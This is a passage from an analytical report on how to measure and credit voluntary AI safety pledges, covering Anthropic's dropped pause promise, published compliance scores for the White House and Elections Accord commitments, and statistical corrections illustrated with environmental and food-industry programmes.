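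The worry about delay returned when governments negotiated a successor to Kyoto. *Crediting early action* (Schneider and Ahonen, 2015) says countries might postpone cuts until their targets were in place, for fear that earlier cuts would bring harder targets. But it also warns that crediting cuts that would have happened anyway could raise total emissions. The paper treats delay as a risk but does not measure it, so even the climate debate gives the third step of the argument only limited support.

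Praise for an AI company has no fixed supply, unlike emissions permits, so it can be given much more freely unless the company wants something in return. If a company cites its 2023 red-teaming when asking to be excused from a 2027 audit, that is much closer to asking for permits, because the public would give up a safeguard in exchange for work the company has already done.

### Separate accounts for conduct and effect

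One objection to counting a company's practices toward a pledge when they predate it is that they are no evidence that the pledge works, though the company may deserve praise for them. A government that presents every good practice among its signatories as the pledge's achievement takes credit for work the companies had done before anyone asked them.

The objection is correct, but it does not mean early adopters should get nothing. An assessor can keep one account of what each company does and since when, and another of only what the pledge changed. Schneider and Ahonen similarly distinguish recognising a country's early cuts from issuing credits for them.

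Suppose company A had six of the pledged practices in place when it signed and has since added one that it was already planning. Company B had one in place when it signed and has since added four, two of them because of the pledge.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Practices in place | 7 | 5 |
| In place before signing | 6 | 1 |
| Due to the pledge | 0 | 2 |

Company A can truthfully say that it does more and did most of it earlier, and the government can rightly take credit for the two practices its pledge produced, both at company B. Either one misleads when it takes credit for what the other did, as when the government announces that its pledge has delivered 12 practices.

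Keeping two accounts also weakens the incentive to delay, because a company that acts early gets an earlier date beside its name. This works only if customers, journalists and officials look at the dates. They may well prefer a single ranking by progress, which would put company B first.

### When a pledge keeps an existing practice in place

Defenders of pledges have a better reply for practices that already existed, which is that a public promise makes them harder to drop. This is true only if the company might otherwise have dropped the practice and the pledge helped keep the company from doing so.

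The effect of a pledge depends on how likely a practice is to lapse without it and how much the pledge lowers that chance. If a practice has a 2 per cent chance of lapsing without a pledge, the pledge can lower that chance by at most 2 percentage points, however binding it is. If the chance is 50 per cent with or without the pledge, the pledge has no effect. A pledge has the most effect on practices that a company is tempted to abandon, provided that the company still honours it when tempted.

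Technology companies do drop safety practices. Free Press' *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* counted 17 policies that Meta, Twitter and YouTube eliminated between November 2022 and November 2023, including rules against election misinformation and protections around political advertising. Free Press is a campaign group and chose which policies to call critical, but such a high count makes it hard to assume that Meta, Google and Twitter would have kept their existing practices without the Elections Accord, which they signed in February 2024.

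The same episode counts against the second condition. According to Free Press, the three companies were retreating from earlier commitments to protect elections, so making those commitments had not been enough to ensure that the companies kept them.

### The pause promise that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's policy offers a closer test. The original version set out levels of safeguards that became stricter as models grew more capable. According to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describes how the policy's exceptions grew. At first Anthropic could loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency". The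 second version also let it do so if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause promise. It also changed the protection of model weights against theft by hostile states from a requirement for future models to a recommendation for the whole industry.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Telling whether a model had crossed a threshold had proved much harder than it expected, so it could not make a convincing public case for a pause. It also said that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards required at higher levels alone. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers could take the lead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME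 in remarks quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that Anthropic's models were below the risk threshold, because a finding of high risk would have forced the company to stop. He does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but he wished the pressure did not exist. He also argued that a company that makes such a promise only to look good will probably abandon it when it would clearly start to constrain what the company does.

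In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic admitted the change in advance, but argued that the company had broken promises people relied on and made future cooperation harder. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, commented there on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". He thought that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for having made the promise.

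Williams and Freund feared that the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that it would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep.

Both sides therefore largely agree that the promise was unlikely to hold, which undermines the claim that pledges restrain companies. They disagree mostly about blame. Habryka also says that Anthropic benefited enormously while the promise stood, because the promise made working there more respectable and quietened critics. If so, the company received credit for restraint that it never had to show. It would be safer to treat credit for any promise as provisional until the company has given something up to keep it.

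However, the pause was a promise about the future, and the argument under test concerns practices already in place. Anthropic has a better record on those. It kept the safeguards it had activated in May 2025 and committed to maintaining them whatever its competitors do. This is weak evidence that the commitment restrained the company, which describes the safeguards' cost as reasonable and might have kept them anyway. It is more telling that, according to Karnofsky, people often objected to colleagues' proposed changes to these safeguards because Anthropic would have to explain the changes in the next update to its public report. That is a small obstacle, but a public commitment could protect an existing practice in this way.

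Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic slowed down anyway, as Amodei (2026) described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* adds that more than 100 additional employees were moving to safety projects and that, according to Amodei, no incident had prompted the delay.

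A company can evidently pause without having promised to. If the old promise to pause had still been in force, Anthropic could have cited the delay as proof that the promise worked, and outsiders would have had trouble disproving that claim.

### What signatories said after the 2024 election

Donald Trump's election in November 2024 was a different test of the White House commitments, because the administration that had asked for them would leave office. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that she expected less federal pressure on companies to act in the public interest. The change should not have mattered much if the companies felt bound by their own promises.

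Yet only three of the 16 signatories reaffirmed promises they had made in public at most 16 months earlier. Others avoided the question. OpenAI's spokesperson, for example, pointed to posts in which Sam Altman congratulated Trump and stressed America's lead in AI. The article quotes no answer from seven companies.

None of the 16 companies renounced the commitments, perhaps because doing so would have been embarrassing. But a company that avoids the question can later drop a practice without contradicting itself. It is unclear from the replies whether any company did drop one, since a company whose press office says nothing may still be testing its models.

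### Misleading claims and the law

The *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2015), usually called the Green Guides, give the US Federal Trade Commission's views on what makes environmental advertising deceptive, and are published in the Code of Federal Regulations. Under section 260.5(c), it is deceptive to claim that a carbon offset represents an emission reduction if the law already required the reduction or the activity behind it. In one example, state law requires a landfill to capture its methane. A company that sells offsets from the landfill deceives its customers, because the capture would have happened whether or not they paid.

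An AI company would be making much the same mistake if it presented a safety framework required by California's SB 53 as an achievement of the 2026 accord. The offset rule covers only legal duties, though. It doesn't address reductions that a company had already planned or would have made for profit, so it covers only part of what economists mean by a lack of additionality.

Two other principles in the guides concern baselines. A maker that raises the recycled content of a rug from 2 to 3 per cent should not advertise "50% more recycled content than before", because the claim, though true, suggests a large improvement. An advertiser that promises "20% more recycled content" should make clear whether it is comparing the product with its own previous one or with a competitor's, unless it can prove both. An AI company would violate the spirit of the first principle if it went from two outside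 testers to three and announced 50 per cent more external testing. It would violate the second if it promised "more testing" without saying what it was comparing with.

The Green Guides do not cover AI safety claims, because they apply only to environmental claims in the marketing of products, packages and services. They also do not bind the public. To act against a company, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to prove deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which is not limited to environmental claims. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their decisions. A company that advertised safety tests it had never run could well fall under this rule. Deception would be harder to prove if the company had run the tests but falsely claimed that a pledge prompted them, because few customers choose an AI model based on why its developer began testing.

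SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their management of it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban applies more clearly to false descriptions of a company's safeguards than to exaggerated claims about what a pledge achieved. Securities law also prohibits materially misleading statements to investors, which has mattered more to Anthropic since its shares began trading on 19 November 2026.

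A company can avoid most of these problems by saying when a practice began and not what caused it. OpenAI could say, for instance, that outside experts have tested its leading models since at least the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and that it promises to continue the testing. If the testing has been continuous, the company gets full credit for starting early without making any claim about what the White House commitments changed.

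## What published compliance scores count

Several groups have graded AI companies on their safety promises or practices. These grades mainly measure how far a company has kept its promises, based only on what it has documented in public.

### Thirty indicators for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues published the most detailed grades for the 2023 White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators and scored all 16 signatories zero or one on each. They awarded points only on public evidence. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship as of 31 December 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 or Amazon's Nova.

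Two of the researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people who awarded points at random about half the time would agree on about half the decisions, so the scorers got (75.6 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 51 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This level of agreement is respectable, but many points were a matter of judgement.

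OpenAI came first with 25 points (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80 per cent), Google (77 per cent) and Microsoft (73 per cent). Apple came last with four points (13 per cent). The mean score was about 53 per cent, and scores differed widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
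| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Socially useful AI | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for people who find flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |

Every indicator counts equally, so public reports are worth seven points and rewards for finding flaws are worth only two. If the eight commitments counted equally instead, the mean would be 49 per cent.

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence of a practice, though the company may still follow it. IBM and Nvidia, for example, sell security services but do not clearly disclose whether they protect their own models in the same way, so both scored zero for protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that publishing every detail of such security could weaken it, but a company that discloses nothing for that reason scores no better than one that leaves its models unprotected.

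The rubric is stricter than the pledge on rewards for finding flaws. Under the White House text, a company can have either a new scheme or an existing one that covers AI, but the rubric gives a point for each. Google and Meta did only the second, so they got half marks even though they had kept the promise as worded. Eight of the 16 companies did at least one of the two, so compliance with the pledge as worded is 50 per cent, compared with the published 34 per cent.

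OpenAI got both of these points, and its first place depends on them. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models. The rubric requires a new scheme to reward reports of model flaws, so if he is right, OpenAI should lose at least one point and its lead over Anthropic. He also thought the promise was so vague that even a scheme with many exclusions arguably complied.

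The rubric is lenient elsewhere. The researchers credited a helpful step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### Why the published figures disagree

The paper has two versions, a preprint and one in the conference proceedings, and their results differ slightly. The mean is 53 per cent in the preprint's abstract and 52 per cent in the published abstract. Both abstracts give 17 per cent for protecting model weights, but the preprint's results section gives 22.9 per cent. The preprint's text and chart also give different scores for two companies. Palantir has 36.7 per cent in the text and 47 per cent in the chart, while Scale AI has 36.7 per cent in the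 text and 40 per cent in the chart. The scores and calculations in this section follow the preprint's chart.

Palantir's score for protecting model weights seems to explain these differences. The preprint's appendix gives the company all three points automatically because, as far as the researchers know, it does not develop frontier models. With those points, the 16 companies have 11 of 48 possible points, or 22.9 per cent. Without them they have 8, or 16.7 per cent, which matches the abstracts. The same three points account for the difference between Palantir's two scores.

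Scale AI's extra point, for sharing information with other companies, appears in the chart but not in the appendix. Removing all four points lowers the mean from 53.3 to 52.5 per cent, so these discrepancies may also explain the lower mean in the published version.

The differences are small for the group but large for Palantir, whose score for protecting model weights is either the best or tied for worst, depending on how one treats a promise that may not apply to it.

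### Automatic passes

Watermarking raises the same problem for half of the signatories. The flagship models of eight companies produced neither sound nor pictures, so they had nothing to watermark, but Wang and colleagues gave each company all four watermarking points. Amazon also got one of its four points because Nova had no audio output. The researchers say that this explains much of the high average for watermarking.

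An automatic pass makes sense when checking whether a company has broken a promise, since Cohere did not break a promise about images by making a model that only writes text. But it is misleading as a measure of how much a company has done. Leaving out the four indicators that Cohere passed automatically lowers its score from 13 out of 30 (43 per cent) to 9 out of 26 (35 per cent). The table gives the same recalculation for all nine companies.

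| Company | Published score | Automatic points | Score without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24/30 (80%) | 4 | 20/26 (77%) |
| Amazon | 20/30 (67%) | 1 | 19/29 (66%) |
| IBM | 16/30 (53%) | 4 | 12/26 (46%) |
| Nvidia | 15/30 (50%) | 4 | 11/26 (42%) |
| Salesforce | 15/30 (50%) | 4 | 11/26 (42%) |
| Palantir | 14/30 (47%) | 7 | 7/23 (30%) |
| Cohere | 13/30 (43%) | 4 | 9/26 (35%) |
| Scale AI | 12/30 (40%) | 4 | 8/26 (31%) |
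| Inflection | 11/30 (37%) | 4 | 7/26 (27%) |

The correction lowers the mean for all 16 companies from 53 to 49 per cent and changes the ranking. Adobe, which makes image models and earned its watermarking points, stays at 37 per cent but moves from below Cohere to above it.

The correction also widens the gap between early and late signatories. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 average 69.0 per cent on the published scores, and the eight that signed in September average 44.6 per cent. Without the automatic points, the averages are about 67 and 37 per cent. Six of the eight September companies had received all four watermarking points automatically, compared with two of the seven July companies.

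This gap is not good evidence that signing earlier made companies safer. Both groups had more than 15 months between signing and scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already matched the commitments. If so, the gap mostly reflects selection, meaning that companies already following the practices are more likely to sign.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum also scored much higher than non-members, averaging 74.4 per cent against 40.7. Part of this gap comes from the rubric, which counted membership as evidence for two of the information-sharing points. Together these are worth about 7 percentage points, so they can explain at most a fifth of the gap.

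### How old the evidence is

The researchers used an automated search for actions since the start of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed. They also accepted some older evidence. Two of Meta's 20 points rest on documents from 2022, one about climate research and one about a course in AI. Salesforce got its point for protecting children because of its role in a task force that the charity Thorn announced in 2019.

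The preprint's appendix cites a source for most points, so a reader can count how many of a company's points rest on documents from before it signed. Wang and colleagues did not make this count, and it can only be rough, because the appendix usually gives just the year. At least two of OpenAI's 25 points rest on such documents, both for the bug bounty programme it announced in April 2023. A third point, for protecting children, cites one document from 2023 and another from 2024.

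The other 22 practices were not necessarily new, since a practice can be older than the document cited for it. Six of OpenAI's points rest on the system card for o1, because o1 was the flagship model when the researchers did their scoring. Two of those six are for internal red-teaming and for publishing the results of adversarial tests, but OpenAI had already published a system card for GPT-4 before the pledge. Counting the documents that predate the pledge therefore gives only the minimum number of practices that do.

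Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each got the point for external red-teaming because they took part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public contest in August 2023. It took place after the July signing but before these four companies signed in September, so the evidence for their point predates their own pledge. Taking part in a single contest is also less than the "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" testing regime that the pledge describes.

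The rubric could measure progress if someone applied it to two dates. An assessor could score OpenAI's practices, including those for GPT-4, as of 21 July 2023, using only documents from before that date, and subtract the result from the December 2024 score. Scoring the other 15 companies the same way would take 450 more yes-or-no decisions, and web archives would supply many of the documents. Part of any increase would still come from companies writing more about what they already did.

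### The Brennan Center's ratings of the Elections Accord

The Brennan Center graded the 27 signatories of the AI Elections Accord in February 2025 and relied much more on the companies' own word. It used their replies to Senator Warner, the progress updates on the accord's website and their answers to its own questions in December 2024. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the raters assumed good faith, read only the replies and the pages linked in them, and did not check the claims against outside sources.

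A company could get "met", "partially met" or "not met" for each of the accord's eight commitments. The Brennan Center left out commitments that did not apply to a company's products, which avoids automatic passes. For example, it exempted Arm, which designs processors, from four of the eight.

A score of "not met" always means that information was missing, not that a company was found to have broken its promise. In 65.5 per cent of cases the company had sent no report, and in the other 34.5 per cent it had left the commitment out of its report. Anthropic got a "not met" for public education because its letter to Warner covered the other seven commitments but left that one out.

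The final rating for each commitment is the best of the three that a company received. Amazon's letter to Warner met three commitments and its December reply met two, and together they gave it five. Combining the reports is fair if the aim is to find everything a company has claimed, but the combined score can't show progress because it isn't tied to a particular date.

Comparing the three reports in order would not solve this, because companies did not always repeat what they had said before. Amazon's score on detecting deceptive content changed from "met" to "not met" only because its later reply did not mention the subject.

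Practices that predate the accord counted toward both full and partial ratings. The evidence for Adobe's rating of "met" on technology includes its part in founding two provenance bodies years before the accord. Arm cited a cybersecurity accord it joined in 2018, which contributed to two ratings of "partially met".

GitHub, by contrast, was rated as meeting only one of the eight commitments, for the rule change it made after signing, while Adobe was rated as meeting four. GitHub scored low partly because its owner, Microsoft, answered for it, and the raters counted only the passages that mentioned GitHub by name. On these ratings, a company with long-standing practices and a thorough press office will usually score higher than one that changed a single rule because of the pledge.

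The ratings also contain at least one inconsistency. Google's update on the accord's website got "partially met" for public education because it gave no specifics. When the Brennan Center later questioned Google, Google referred to the same update, and that answer got "met". This did not affect Google's final rating, since its more detailed letter to Warner had already earned a "met".

### New disclosures and new practices

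Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) has scored major AI developers since 2023 on 100 indicators of what they disclose. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. The index is relevant to any pledge that includes a promise of public reporting, though it does not assess any particular pledge.

Unlike the other scores, the 2024 edition separated information that was new to the public from what was already available. Developers submitted reports on their models, and on average a developer disclosed new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. The mean score was 58.

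If all those disclosures earned a point, the mean without them would have been 58 − 16.6 = 41.4, compared with a mean of 37 in 2023. Most of the apparent 21-point rise would then come from information that developers released for the index. The comparison is rough, partly because the two editions did not cover exactly the same companies.

A company may disclose a practice long after adopting it. Suppose a company has removed personal data from its training material since 2021 but first says so in 2024. The disclosure is progress if the company had pledged to publish how it trains its models, but not if it had pledged to remove personal data, because it was already doing that.

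The mean then fell to about 41 in the latest edition, from 2025. Stanford University (2025) reported that Meta had dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, and said these companies had become much less transparent. But the researchers also changed the original indicators for the first time that year. According to Stanford CRFM, they added some and made several others harder to satisfy.

The group of companies also changed. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney were new among the 13 in the 2025 edition. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives an average of 30 for DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba. Meta scored 31, so DeepSeek and Alibaba must have averaged about 30, which pulled the mean down.

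Meta and Mistral were in both editions, so new entrants cannot explain the falls in their scores, but harder indicators might explain part of them. Finding out how much would require scoring the companies' 2024 disclosures against the 2025 indicators. Until that is done, the 2025 scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. This also undermines the more favorable comparison on the index's own page, that the 2025 mean was still 4 points higher than in 2023. Despite the change in indicators, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before.

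Transparency scores also tend to be higher for companies that engage with the index. In 2025, companies that prepared their own reports and worked with the researchers on them scored considerably higher than the rest. IBM ranked first for transparency, although it was seventh on the White House commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all did better than IBM on those commitments but finished in the middle for transparency. The two rankings measure different things, and neither is based on how much companies have improved.

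### The AI Safety Index as a baseline for the 2026 accord

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on their safety work in general. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies. Its stated aims are to make their practices comparable and to put their reputations at stake.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that seven experts graded the companies using 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The evidence window closed on 3 June 2026. A closing date limits how recent a practice can be but not how old, so a safeguard from 2023 and one from May 2026 can both count towards a grade for current practice.

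Changes in rank between editions are a poor measure of progress. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta therefore gained one of its two places by passing xAI, and could have done so without improving.

Repeated assessments are better at detecting when a company promises less than it used to, because a single score would not show the earlier promise. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

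The Summer 2026 edition is unusually useful for judging the White House Accord on Super Intelligence because its evidence window closed almost four months before the signing on 29 September. The index covers five of the six signatories, all except Nvidia, and whatever the reviewers recorded about those companies' controls and governance cannot be a result of the signing. The baseline is incomplete because it omits anything the companies did over the summer or kept private. But an assessor in 2027 will have few other records from before the signing that were not written to make the accord look good or bad.

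## How to correct a measured effect

To measure a pledge's effect, an assessor has to estimate how much of the companies' progress would have happened without it and subtract that from the total. Economists usually do this in steps, each of which removes one rival explanation and rests on an assumption that nobody can fully check.

Suppose some AI companies sign a pledge, and an index scores both signatories and non-signatories from 0 to 100 on the share of pledged practices they have in place. On the signing date, signatories average 40 points and non-signatories 30. Two years later, they average 70 and 50. In the table, S and N are the average scores of signatories and non-signatories, 0 marks the signing date, and 1 marks the later date.

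| Correction | Formula | In the example | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | S₁ − S₀ | 70 − 40 | 30 |
| Difference-in-differences | (S₁ − S₀) − (N₁ − N₀) | 30 − 20 | 10 |
| Earlier trends | Last estimate − years × gap in yearly gains before signing | 10 − 2 × 4 | 2 |
| Selection | (S₁ − S₀) − gain among comparable non-signatories | 30 − 28 | 2 |
| Old practices, newly published | Last estimate − (signatories' points from them − non-signatories' points from them) | 2 − (5 − 2) | −1 |

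### Before and after

The gain of 30 points equals the pledge's effect only if signatories would otherwise have stayed at 40. That assumption is hardly ever plausible in an industry that changes as fast as AI, and it is often wrong in slower ones. *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments* describes a study of trans fats around the time of England's Responsibility Deal. The share of adults who ate more trans fats than the recommended limit fell from 57 per cent to 2.5 per cent. But the later figure comes from the deal's first year, and 91 per cent of the organisations that signed the trans fat pledge had already removed these fats or were removing them when the deal began.

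### Difference-in-differences

A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the change among non-signatories, here 20 points, from the change among signatories. The two groups can start at different levels, but the estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that the signatories would also have gained 20 points without the pledge.

Assuming that the signatories would have gained as many points as the non-signatories is a choice. The non-signatories' average grew by two thirds, from 30 to 50. At the same rate of growth, the signatories would have reached 40 × 50/30 = 66.7, and the effect is 3.3 points. Alternatively, companies may tend to close the same share of their remaining distance to 100. The non-signatories closed 20 of their 70 missing points, or 28.6 per cent. The signatories would then have reached 40 + 0.286 × 60 = 57.1, and the effect is 12.9 points. The assessor can't tell from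 the four averages which assumption is right, so they should pick the scale before seeing the results.

A comparison group can also show that a measure worked when it appears to have failed. Transport for London restricted advertisements for food high in fat, salt or sugar. This was a rule rather than a voluntary pledge, but the calculation is the same. *The health, cost and equity impacts of restrictions on the advertisement* reports that purchases of such food rose over time both in London and in the comparison group, the north of England. London households bought about 1,000 fewer calories of it a week than the northern households' purchases implied. A before-and-after comparison would have suggested that the restrictions had not worked.

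### Earlier trends

Scores from before the signing date show whether the two groups were already moving apart. In the example, the future signatories had been gaining 14 points a year and the others 10. If that gap of 4 points a year had continued, it would account for 8 of the 10 points, leaving 2.

Subtracting 8 points assumes that the gap would have continued, which may be wrong. Companies tend to adopt the easy practices first, so the signatories might have slowed down as they approached the top of the scale, in which case 8 points is too much. It is also too much if the signatories hurried to adopt practices in the months before signing because they expected the pledge, since that makes their earlier trend look too steep.

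The corrected effect can also depend on how far back the trend is measured. For chocolate and confectionery, *Changes in household food and drink purchases following restrictions on the advertisement*, the original London study, repeated its calculation using a shorter period before the restrictions, because the assumption of parallel trends did not hold over the longer one. The result was similar. An assessor with only two earlier scores could not have run that check.

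### Selection

Because companies choose whether to sign, signatories may already be ahead of non-signatories. Difference-in-differences removes this gap if it is constant, and a trend correction removes a steady difference in the rate of progress. Neither method corrects for other differences that would have affected companies' later progress, so assessors also try to compare signatories with similar non-signatories.

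Suppose three quarters of the signatories are large companies, but only one quarter of the non-signatories are. Over the two years, large non-signatories gained 32 points and small ones gained 16, which gives the average of 20 (0.25 × 32 + 0.75 × 16). If the non-signatories had the signatories' mix of sizes, their average gain would have been 0.75 × 32 + 0.25 × 16 = 28. The corrected effect is then 30 − 28 = 2 points.

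This matches the result of the trend correction, since in this example the signatories were improving faster only because more of them were large. An assessor who made both corrections in full would subtract the same 8 points twice and get −6.

Reweighting corrects only for differences that the assessor can see. If a company signed because it had just hired a head of safety who would have tightened its testing anyway, matching it with a rival of the same size does not correct for that hire.

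Selection can also run the other way, when the companies with the most to improve join. The food review describes an Australian study of salt in processed meat between 2010 and 2017. Sodium fell by 11 per cent in products from companies in a government partnership and did not change in other products. The partners' products were still saltier at the end, with 898 milligrams of sodium per 100 grams against 717, so comparing only the final levels would have made the partnership look harmful. The fall is some evidence that the partnership worked, though the reviewers rated the study as low quality, and companies with saltier products had more salt to remove.

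### Old practices published for the first time

As Wang and colleagues point out, companies control their own scores when an assessor relies on what they publish, so a score can rise when a company describes an old practice for the first time. In the example, 5 points of the signatories' 30-point gain come from practices that they already followed when they signed but made public only later. The same is true of 2 points of the non-signatories' 20-point gain, since they also publish more over time. These points belong in the baselines, which rise to 45 for signatories and 32 for non-signatories. The gains fall to 25 and 18, and the difference between them falls to 7. Subtracting 8 for the earlier trends leaves an effect of −1.

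The correction requires dates for each practice and assumes that the earlier trends do not have the same flaw. If the signatories were already publishing old practices faster than the others before the pledge, part of the 4-point gap reflects faster publication rather than a difference in conduct.

The corrected estimate of −1 point is uncertain, especially if the groups are small. Suppose that each group has eight companies and that the gains within each group have a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard error of the difference is then √(12²/8 + 12²/8) = 6 points, and a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 13 points either way. Even if all the corrections are right, the data are compatible with any effect from −14 to +12 points. The assessor has not detected an effect, but this does not show that the pledge had none, or that it did harm. With the same spread, even the uncorrected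 10 points could be due to chance.

### The 33/50 programme

Researchers have applied several of these corrections to 33/50, a voluntary programme that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in February 1991. The agency asked companies to cut their releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995, compared with 1988. About 1,300 companies joined. They received publicity and certificates, and faced no penalty for dropping out. The EPA reported that the 50 per cent goal was reached in 1994, a year early, according to *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011).

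In *Toxic Substances* (1994), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, questioned the 595 million pounds of reductions that the EPA had reported for 1988 to 1992. About 40 per cent of the reductions came before the programme existed, and about 26 per cent came from companies that had not joined.

GAO did not say how far the 40 per cent of cuts made before the launch overlapped with the 26 per cent made by non-participants. If they did not overlap, participants' cuts after the launch made up 100 − 40 − 26 = 34 per cent of the total. If all of the non-participants' cuts came before the launch, the figure is 60 per cent. Participants therefore cut between about 200 and 360 million pounds after the launch, and the programme may have caused only some of those cuts.

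The early baseline made the first goal much easier to meet. In a companion report, GAO put the total cut at 40 per cent, against the interim goal of 33 per cent. If two fifths of that cut came before the launch, it had already reached about 16 per cent, almost half the goal, when the EPA sent its first invitations.

GAO also compared the 17 chemicals with others that companies had to report. Those fell substantially too, although nobody had promised to reduce them. GAO suspected that changes in production or other outside causes might explain much of the result.

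This still doesn't show whether participants did better than they would have anyway. Vidovic and Khanna compared cuts made between 1991 and 1995, which excludes any made before the launch.

| Group | Participants' cut | Non-participants' cut | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies with EPA data | 41.8% | 30.4% | 11.4 points |
| Publicly owned companies in the study | 42.4% | 43.6% | −1.2 points |
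| All facilities of participating companies | 52.3% | 39.5% | 12.8 points |
| Facilities in the study | 46.3% | 42.8% | 3.5 points |

The programme looks fairly successful on the full list. But GAO's figures imply that the average participant released about nine times as much of the targeted chemicals as the average non-participant, so the first row compares quite different companies. The advantage disappears among publicly owned companies, which are probably more alike. Vidovic and Khanna caution that this smaller sample may not be representative, so the second row is not necessarily the better comparison.

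They then corrected for selection with a statistical model, in three stages:

1. They estimated how likely each company was to join, based on its emissions, government inspections and other characteristics.
2. They estimated how likely each facility of a participating company was to make its own commitment, adding a term from the first stage to correct for the fact that these companies had chosen to join.
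3. They used the predicted likelihood in place of the facility's actual decision and estimated how participation related to emissions, taking account of the previous year's emissions.

The method requires a factor that affects whether a facility joins but does not otherwise affect its later emissions. Vidovic and Khanna used three: whether the EPA had invited the parent company in its first round, how the facility's emissions had changed between 1988 and 1990, and the facility's share of the parent company's emissions. The second is doubtful because a facility that had just made large cuts may have had fewer left to make.

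Participation had no statistically significant effect in two of the three main versions of the model. In the third, which accounted for inspections, participating facilities emitted significantly less. The paper nonetheless concludes that "in all cases" participation was not associated with a decline.

The two statistically insignificant results are also very imprecise. In the first version, participants' emissions are estimated to be about 43 per cent lower, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 75 per cent lower to 29 per cent higher. Results this imprecise do not show that the programme achieved nothing.

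The study's comparison facilities belonged to companies that had joined the programme, and those companies' promises may have led the facilities to cut emissions too. The study therefore tests whether a facility's own commitment added anything, and could miss an effect of the parent company's promise. Vidovic and Khanna tried a larger sample that included facilities of companies outside the programme, and again found no significant effect.

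Other researchers reached more favourable conclusions. Khanna and Damon (1999) and Bi and Khanna (2009) found that the programme reduced emissions. Innes and Sam (2008) did as well, and they also found that regulators gave participants less scrutiny, which would have been a real incentive to join. On the other side are Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, and Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*. (The Khanna who wrote with Damon and Bi is not the one who wrote with Vidovic.)

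The disagreement is partly about method and partly about data. When Vidovic and Khanna applied Bi and Khanna's method to their own data, the estimated effect had the opposite sign, and participants appeared to emit more. Two decades of work have therefore established that the EPA's headline figure greatly overstated the programme's effect, but not how large the effect was.

This was possible only because federal law already required companies to report their toxic releases, whether or not they joined the programme, and AI researchers have no such record. Even the toxic release data had faults, because companies sometimes changed how they estimated their waste from year to year, as GAO found. The government also first published the data shortly before the programme began, so companies may have cut their emissions because the public could now see them, rather than because of the programme.

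### The food industry's calorie pledge

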